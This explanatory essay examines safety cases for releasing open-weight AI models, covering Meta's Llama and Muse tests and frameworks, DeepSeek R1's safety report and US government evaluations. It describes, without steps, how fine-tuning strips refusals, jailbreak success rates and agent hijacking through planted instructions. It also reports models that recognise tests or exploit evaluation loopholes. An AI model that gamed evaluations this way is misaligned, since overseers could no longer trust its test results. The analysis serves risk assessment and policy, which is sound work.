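# Safety arguments for releasing open-weight AI models when dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out

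## What publishing a model's weights takes away from a safety argument

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Many developers keep them private. Users then send requests to the developer's servers, through a chat window or a programming interface (an API), and receive only the answers. Meta with its Llama models, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and since August 2025 OpenAI with gpt-oss have instead published weights on the internet. People often call such models "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, prefer "open-weight", because developers usually don't release the training code or data.

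There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some safety research requires, and can repeat each other's experiments on a version that no provider can change or retire. Smaller firms can build on work they could never have afforded, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) stresses that downloading a finished model is one of the few ways countries without much computing power can gain an AI capacity of their own, and warns that restrictions may push use into places where nobody can observe it. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, benefits like these may outweigh the added risk. The harder cases are models whose developers cannot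 confidently rule out dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, mostly in biology, chemistry or cyberattack.

### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people have access to them, and users can customise them more deeply and run them locally. The developer cannot take back access and cannot monitor or moderate use.

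The most obvious loss is the ability to recall the model. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but deletion doesn't remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Publishing the weights also makes flaws harder to repair, because the company can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, whereas a company that hosts a model can fix it for every user at once.

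Publishing the weights also takes away safeguards that run outside the model. A hosted service normally uses separate software to scan requests and answers, keep logs and support account bans, and none of that software is in the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the model, which helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but users can trivially disable it, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

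Trained refusals are included when a model's weights are published, because the training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests changes the weights themselves. But anyone with the weights and modest skill can remove the refusals quickly and cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Each misuser doesn't have to repeat the work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one competent team can remove a model's refusals and post the result for ordinary users to download. They add that further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which itself develops and publishes the open-weight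 GLM models.

Gomes objects that this weakness is not unique to open weights, citing an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. This is a fair reason not to treat a hosted model as safe by default. But as Toh and Jain observe, a host can notice such a fine-tuning job and close the account. A developer that has released its weights will probably never learn that someone has done the same thing on their own computer.

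### Which supports survive publication

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write *safety cases*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable "in a given operational context". The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

The words "in a given operational context" are important here. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary hosted model. The case specifies who can use the model (anyone with a free account) and how that use is monitored (an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff). It also allows for some improvement after release, including one year of expected progress in prompting and surrounding tools. When progress uses up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. A developer that has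 published the weights can also write a new case, but if that case fails, the developer can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument with an analogy about a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Arguments about misuse of current models rely mainly on inability and control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses an inability case for misuse while the model lacks the dangerous skill, and a case based on explicit countermeasures once the model has it. Trustworthiness would not help a publisher much, since a user who can retrain the model can also change whether it behaves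 well.

In practice the release argument for a hosted model has four supports.

| Support | For a hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Tests show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards | Survives, but has to hold for modified versions too |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals and outside filters block harmful requests | Users can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters |
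| Monitoring | The developer sees suspicious use, bans accounts and learns about new kinds of attack | Gone for every downloaded copy |
| Withdrawal | The developer can restrict, repair or retire the model | Gone; closing the download page only slows the spread |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer, which hires testers to attack its safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer uses that estimate in a quantitative model of how much the safeguards deter misuse, updates the resulting risk estimate during deployment, and responds quickly when it rises. If the weights are public, evading the safeguards takes only the small effort of removing the model's refusals. The developer also has no usage data for updating the risk estimate and no means of responding.

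Publishing a model's weights weakens even an argument from inability, which does not depend on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) phrases the inability claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". In its template for cyberattack, the developer deals with familiar kinds of attack by picking the least demanding scenarios that would still do harm, such as a technically minded non-expert who, with the model's help, performs like a cybersecurity apprentice against critical infrastructure. The developer turns each scenario into *proxy tasks*, such as hacking exercises in a sealed environment, and shows that the model does not lift people to the higher level. Nobody can write a proxy task for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after deployment, a promise to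 revise the case, and an effective response. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open system offline and that the safety case for such a system may therefore need more foresight. This understates the problem, because their argument about novel attacks depends on the developer still being able to act.

Publishing the weights also changes which models the inability claim must cover. Toh and Jain argue that an evaluation of the published version provides little information about its derivatives, which other people may have retrained, merged with other models or connected to new tools. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and count it as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data still helps to some degree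 after publication, because the model never acquires the knowledge and a later user has less to recover. Filtering supports the inability claim by reducing what the model can do, and it has to happen before or during training.

### When tests stop showing inability

A proxy task is easier than the real task, so failing it is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that cannot solve a beginner's hacking exercise, for example, is very unlikely to run a serious attack. But solving the exercise does not show that a model could run one, because the exercise leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult, such as defenders who respond. A test therefore supports an inability argument only while models do badly on it.

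A test is *saturated* once scores approach the maximum. It can then no longer show that a model lacks the ability being tested, or distinguish a somewhat capable model from a very capable one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. The study covered language-model benchmarks in general, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous-capability tests are saturated. Developers can write harder tests, but this takes time and expert labour. Low scores have also become somewhat weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

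A dangerous capability is "not ruled out" when a developer can no longer show that it is absent but has no proof that it is present. Showing that it is present would take positive evidence, such as a trial in which novices with the model complete a realistic task that novices without it cannot. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and weapons of mass destruction. It launched the model under stricter security and deployment protections, the ASL-3 Standard, without having established that the model needed them, and said that it would continue testing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The same difficulty has since arisen with other capabilities. Anthropic (2026) wrote of its threshold for automated AI research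 that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

A host can take precautions under this kind of doubt fairly easily by adding protections, continuing to test, and relaxing or tightening the protections as results come in. A publisher can gain time by releasing in stages or by giving vetted researchers access first, both of which Tse and colleagues recommend, but when it publishes the weights, it has to treat an unresolved question as settled.

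Much of the disagreement over particular releases comes down to who has to prove what. Under a rule that Buhl and colleagues take from safety engineering, a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability, and needs another argument. Kapoor and colleagues instead ask whether anyone has shown that open models add to the danger.

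### The two arguments that remain

Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer rely on safeguards, monitoring or withdrawal. When they also can't be sure that the model is incapable of serious harm, they have mostly relied on two arguments. The first is that the release adds little to what people can already do. The second is that even the most harmful version of the model would stay below a danger threshold. To support this second argument, the developer trains the model further for harmful ability before release and tests the result, a procedure known as *worst-case fine-tuning*. OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly in this way. The procedure addresses the objection that tests of the released version don't show what modified versions can do, but it has all the weaknesses of the tests used to score the modified model.

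The argument from small additions is about *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the release − risk in the world without it

*Absolute risk* is the total risk from a model's capabilities, whatever else is available. Absolute and marginal risk can support opposite conclusions about release. A model that could take a novice most of the way through a dangerous procedure has a high absolute risk. But if an equally able model is already free to download, the marginal risk of publishing this one may be close to zero, and a developer could defend the release on that ground while accepting everything a critic says about the procedure. The result of a worst-case fine-tuning test with a fixed threshold doesn't depend on what other models exist.

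The argument then depends on the baseline, meaning the models or tools used to represent the world without the release. If the only equally capable model is hosted, its capabilities are behind filters and account checks, and comparing test scores alone would wrongly treat them as available to everyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to seven months in mid-2026 and described that gap as time for defenders to prepare. An open release that matches a hosted model uses up that time, even if it is no more capable than existing models.

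### Where the marginal-risk approach came from

Kapoor and colleagues set out the approach in February 2024. Their complaint was that studies of misuse had shown that open models could produce harmful material without asking whether the same material was a web search away. They proposed six steps for any given misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
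2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could meet that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but left them insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, with documented victims, and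 the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones.

The cybersecurity finding reflects conditions at the time. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and Kapoor and colleagues then knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They also declined to call marginal-risk analysis a complete framework for release decisions, because it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Companies that cite marginal risk as their reason to publish are relying on it for more than its originators did.

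The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked for a report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments before publishing the report in July 2024. The commenters generally favoured a marginal analysis. They included civil-society groups and Meta, which had its own models to release.

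NTIA made the test stricter than a simple comparison with the internet. A risk counted as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. Under the last condition, every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model", a caution that defenders of particular releases seldom repeat. NTIA wanted the approach mainly to keep regulators from treating open models more harshly than comparable closed ones.

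In mid-2024, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it (partly by tracking how long open models take to catch up with closed ones), and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also acknowledged that because researchers mostly study models that are already out, evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might arrive only after its release.

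## Llama: tests of whether the model helps more than a web search

Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023. By early 2025 it had run experiments with human participants and adopted a framework with risk thresholds. In both, Meta mainly asked how much the model added to what people could already do.

### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta offered the weights of the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, only to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, they complained that Meta had done little to vet applicants and that the model was now available to anyone "without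 monitoring or oversight". Next TV, in *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*, quoted a harsher criticism, that Meta seemed to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment in advance of release". The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was public.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, VentureBeat reported, but told staff that day that Meta remained committed to open science. Defenders of open-source AI called the letter a threat to their field.

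The senators had a point about access, because giving weights to vetted researchers first works only while every recipient keeps them private. Tse and colleagues recommend this staged access as a precaution. The senators listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as harms. Meta's later tests focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which could do far more damage and whose victims are much harder to identify in advance.

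### Llama 2: refusals and red-teaming

Meta published Llama 2 openly in July 2023, with a licence that allowed most commercial use. As safety evidence, its paper on the model reported how often the chat versions gave unsafe answers to a large set of hostile prompts. It also described red-teaming, in which more than 350 people deliberately tried to draw harmful output from the model. Some of these tests concerned nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta described the findings on weapons as marginal and said it had mitigated them.

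Refusal rates and red-teaming don't support an inability argument very well. A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses to help rather than whether it can, and anyone with the weights can change how often it refuses. Red-teamers may discover a dangerous ability, but they may also find nothing because the model refused or because they asked the wrong questions.

Meta's more systematic cyber tests came five months after the release. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) covered seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. On average, the models suggested code with security flaws in 30% of test cases, which mainly endangers programmers who accept the suggestions. The suite also scored how readily a model complied with requests to help with cyberattacks. Meta had not yet tested whether attackers would do better with that help.

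### Llama 3.1: the uplift studies

That changed in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed close to the best closed models of the time. In an essay published with the model, Zuckerberg proposed that assessments of harm start with whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through Google. Meta tested this with two *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

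For the cyberattack study, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each person spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a second exercise of similar difficulty with the search engine and Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) found no statistically significant increase in how much of the attack people completed with the model, though novices benefited marginally.

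*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, reports the chemical and biological study. Teams of two, some with no formal training and others with a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. The control teams could use the internet. The other teams could also use a Llama 3 model with web search, a store of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Specialists scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and probability of success. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions separately, and judged the risk from release to be low.

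These tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate, because they measure how much the model helps a person. The baseline was also demanding for Meta, because the control group had web search but no AI model. A model that adds nothing to a web search will hardly add anything to a web search plus GPT-4. However, the chemical and biological study measured planning on paper, so it could not show whether the model would help someone whose laboratory experiment was failing.

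Meta's other evidence was a comparison with rival models. Wan and colleagues had several models try to persuade a simulated victim, itself a language model, to open a malicious file. Human graders scored GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 out of 5 for persuasiveness, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62, and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22b 1.53. The researchers concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than the available alternatives. But OpenAI can monitor GPT-4 Turbo for phishing campaigns, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy of Llama. The remedy Wan and colleagues proposed was for the hosts of "benevolently hosted" models to monitor use.

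On another test, however, Llama 3.1 405B did 23% better than GPT-4 Turbo at exploiting flaws in small programs, and better than every other model tested. Wan and colleagues argued instead that the model's ability was still low in absolute terms, writing that the result was no breakthrough and that the toy programs did not reflect real software. In a simulated ransomware attack, the model working alone failed at exploitation and at keeping its access to the machine. Meta's case for Llama 3.1 therefore rested partly on marginal risk and partly on the model's inability, depending on the test.

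### What a null result of this size can exclude

A study may find no significant uplift because the model is useless to attackers or because the study was too small to detect a benefit. Which explanation is reasonable depends largely on the number of participants.

Suppose that 30% of novices complete a hacking exercise unaided. With 31 people in each of two separate groups, the model would have to raise that figure to about 64% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raised it to 45%, only about one such study in four would detect the difference. Meta tested the same people twice and counted completed phases of the attack, which can make a study more sensitive than this calculation implies. But results varied widely between participants, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

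Another difficulty is that everyone worked without the model first and with it second, so the study can't separate the model's effect from practice, tiredness and any difference between the two exercises. The study can still rule out that an hour with Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window turned most novices into competent attackers, but a moderate improvement remains possible. That matters because any number of people can download the model and use it for much longer than an hour.

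The chemical and biological study is harder to judge. Meta wrote that a preliminary study had shown the main study's sample to be large enough, but it published neither the number of teams nor a confidence interval, so readers cannot work out how large an uplift the study would have missed.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a more careful design. The experimenters paired 40 participants by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses) and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone worked on the same network for eight hours, long enough for those with the agent to learn how to use it. Random assignment removes the problem of task order. With 20 people in each group, the study would still miss moderate effects on a simple pass-or-fail outcome. An agent working alone on the same network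 never gained a foothold on any internal machine, so tests of a model by itself cannot replace studies with people.

### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test

Even a very large study would have covered only the model that Meta tested. Wan and colleagues list as a limitation that their simulated ransomware attack did not explore fine-tuning, additional tools or more elaborate ways of running the model as an agent.

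Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has, and Meta allowed for this in the phishing test by using a "helpful-only" version with no safety training. But an attacker could also train the model further on hacking or biology, which may give it new abilities. None of the published Llama 3.1 tests estimated how much ability such training could add. OpenAI later tried to estimate this for gpt-oss with worst-case fine-tuning.

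Meta also published filters with the model. The main one, Llama Guard 3, is a smaller model that checks requests and answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it cut violations of Meta's safety policies by 65% on average across its benchmarks. In English, checking both requests and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. A company building a customer-service chatbot might well accept the extra refusals, but someone planning an attack would not install the filter. These figures therefore support the case that Llama can be used responsibly, but they are almost no evidence that publishing it was safe.

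### "Uniquely enable": the Frontier AI Framework

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when it would hold a model back, fulfilling a promise AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Meta still strongly favoured releasing models openly. TechRadar, in *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, quoted its view that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential".

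The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as low-skilled people obtaining known biological weapons, and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each. Meta then rates a model by what it would contribute to those scenarios. In the original version, the highest rating depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario.

Asking whether a model uniquely enables an attack is a marginal test, and it makes it hard to show that a model is dangerous. Suppose two models can each guide a novice through every step of an attack. The novice could use either one, so neither uniquely enables the attack. The framework's scope was also marginal, because it covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. A new model that only equalled a dangerous existing one could fall outside it.

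The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in its commentary *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that "uniquely" was unclear and narrowed the thresholds. It also criticised Meta for considering only misuse and not harm from AI agents acting on their own. Another weakness was the boundary between the top two levels. A "high" model gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it, while a "critical" one uniquely enabled it. Testers would find it hard to tell significant uplift from enablement, yet their rating determined whether Meta withheld the model or stopped developing it.

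Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It reported targeted tests and red-teaming for chemical, biological and cyber risks and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. It published no uplift study comparable to those for Llama 3.1. Public argument about Llama 4 was mostly about its benchmark results. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions, which would have inflated its scores, and Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories.

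### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The change made it easier for a model to be rated dangerous, but it also weakened the consequences of that rating.

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and the risk cannot be mitigated: stop development | Substantially contributes to a scenario during development, or uniquely enables one on deployment with no way to mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
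| High | Gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Could substantially contribute to a scenario on deployment: deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Gives no significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute: deploy |

In the new version, a model uniquely enables an outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor", and substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". Two equally capable models can both be material factors, so the availability of an equally useful model from another developer is no longer enough to decide the rating. The new version also covers any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, substantially contribute to a scenario.

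Meta still makes the marginal comparison in its measurements, but with two different baselines. Its framework includes an outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools but no general-purpose AI. In Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". In 2024, the control group had only the internet. A control group that can use published models will do better as those models improve, so Meta's uplift studies now have the same rising baseline as NTIA's test.

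Meta now treats open release separately in its testing. Before publishing weights, it commits to training the model further in the relevant domains, estimating the most the model could do, and assuming that adversaries can retrain it. For cyberattack, it begins with simple exercises against a single, lightly defended target. If the model's success rate, given ten attempts, stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and withholds that deployment until it completes harder tests. One result that would confirm the high rating is a start-to-finish break-in to a corporate-scale network that doesn't set off the standard alarms. This rule is close to a fixed threshold, and it addresses the main objection to the Llama 3.1 tests.

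The mitigations fit open release less well. Meta may release a high-rated model once safeguards reduce its risk to moderate, but the safeguards it describes are mostly refusals, filters, monitoring and identity checks. Its example for biology is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time under each of a range of typical attacks. Passing that test would be weak evidence that the model would stay safe after a user retrained its weights. If Meta strictly applied its own assumption about adversaries, a high-rated model could hardly qualify for open release, and the old instruction not to release it would have made that clearer.

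### What Meta publishes now

Zuckerberg began to retreat from open release before the revision. In 2024 he had said that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company does not depend on selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first major model after Llama 4, without publishing the weights.

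Meta resumed open releases that summer. On 10 August, it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the model card, Meta rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. When Muse Spark 1.3 appeared in September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October, it published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, under its own licence with limited commercial terms. Meta thus publishes some of its strong models and keeps others closed.

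The reasons are broader than those Meta gave for Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published with Muse Glimmer, calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and argues that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. This argument for wide distribution may be right, but it applies equally to every model, however capable, so it cannot help decide which ones are too dangerous to release.

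Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the thresholds for release in what the company now calls its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that it received additional safety training because its weights would be public. Users can undo that training, so the safety case depends mainly on the threshold tests. Low scores on those tests may be hard to trust, however. Meta's safety report on the original Muse Spark disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had found that model to have the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) Apollo had yet seen.

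Meta could also have argued that releasing Muse Spark Open would add little risk beyond that of models already available. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin but behind the best Chinese ones, which anyone could already download. Meta did not use that comparison as a safety argument in its announcement. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", by which time the weights would already be public.

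## DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models: releases judged mostly by outside testers

Meta ran limited tests of Llama 3.1 but published the results with the model. The Chinese developers whose models later overtook Llama have usually published less about dangerous capabilities and taken longer to do so. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 and followed it with V3.1 and V3.2. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models. Much of the public evidence about the safety of both families comes from outsiders who tested the models after the weights were released. Most of these testers focused on questions other than whether the models could help someone cause severe harm.

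The consultancy SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026 and found public safety results for 31, or 3.6%, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Only nine releases had results published by the day the model became available. The survey would miss any test that a developer ran but kept private. A developer also hardly needs a bioweapons test for every small model in a family, though it does need one for its strongest models.

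### R1's safety results came after its weights

R1 is a *reasoning model*, meaning that it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on its earlier open-weight model V3, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence, along with several smaller models it had trained to reason in the same way.

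In September 2025, *Nature* published an expanded, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that added a long safety report. The report uses leaderboard scores the team recorded in April 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have finished it before releasing R1 in January.

Guo and colleagues write that a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, can make R1 produce plans for manufacturing explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that anyone can weaken a public model's protections by fine-tuning it. They measured how often jailbreaks succeed, but they did not measure how much more workable the plans had become or test a fine-tuned version.

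For the main experiment they wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. They then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran the test again. They tested R1 both on its own and behind the "risk control system" of DeepSeek's hosted service. That system checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends any conversation that matches to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer.

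| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk controls | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk controls | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Guo and colleagues call R1 without risk controls "relatively unsafe" and put GPT-4o in the same group. The controls cut the jailbreak figure from 85.9% to 4.3%, largely by rejecting 87% of the prompts. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include these controls, although DeepSeek recommends that companies running it add a similar system.

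Some of the paper's conclusions are more favourable than its figures support. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions and for a test in 50 languages, where R1 without the risk controls scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. They also write that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well, but without the risk controls it gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, the worst result of any model they tested.

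Even the worst of these numbers is weak evidence about severe harm. The 28 topics range from terrorism to marital fidelity, and an answer can break a content rule without helping a criminal. As with Llama 2, refusal rates don't measure how much the model can help someone once it stops refusing. Meta had tried to measure this for Llama 3.1 with its uplift studies. DeepSeek's safety report contains no uplift study and no test of R1's ability in biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattack.

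### CAISI: a comparison of American and "adversary" AI

The US government published its own tests in the same month as the *Nature* paper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

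NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 followed these instructions 12 times as often as those running on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist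 Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the agency's tasks include assessing the state of international competition. This context helps explain which comparisons CAISI emphasised, but it does not make the measurements wrong.

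Most of the findings concern whether an American company should build on DeepSeek, since hijacking and propaganda harm the people who use a model in good faith. The cyber result is the most useful for judging whether publishing V3.1 endangered anyone else, and it favours DeepSeek because a model that is worse at hacking is safer to publish. Lutnick offered this weakness as a reason to avoid DeepSeek's models, but it is also the best evidence in the evaluation that releasing them did little harm.

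CAISI's evaluation would be better evidence if its headline comparison used an open-weight model as the baseline. It used the best American model, which is available only as a hosted service, while an attacker who wants a private copy would have to choose among open-weight models. CAISI tested one of these, gpt-oss, but the announcement does not give its scores separately, so readers cannot tell whether V3.1 added anything to what attackers could already download. The jailbreak figures have the same problem, because OpenAI cannot stop users from removing gpt-oss's refusals either.

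Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) gives a very different assessment of Chinese capabilities, judging that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even passed them. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if they compare Chinese models with different rivals, since Chinese models could lead among open-weight models while trailing the best hosted American ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* advises policymakers to look closely at how people use the models. One reason to do so is that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, according to CAISI.

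### The case from trailing the frontier

DeepSeek's own papers suggest that releasing its models should add little danger because they trail the best closed ones, and that publishing them helps research. The papers do not present these points as a safety argument for release.

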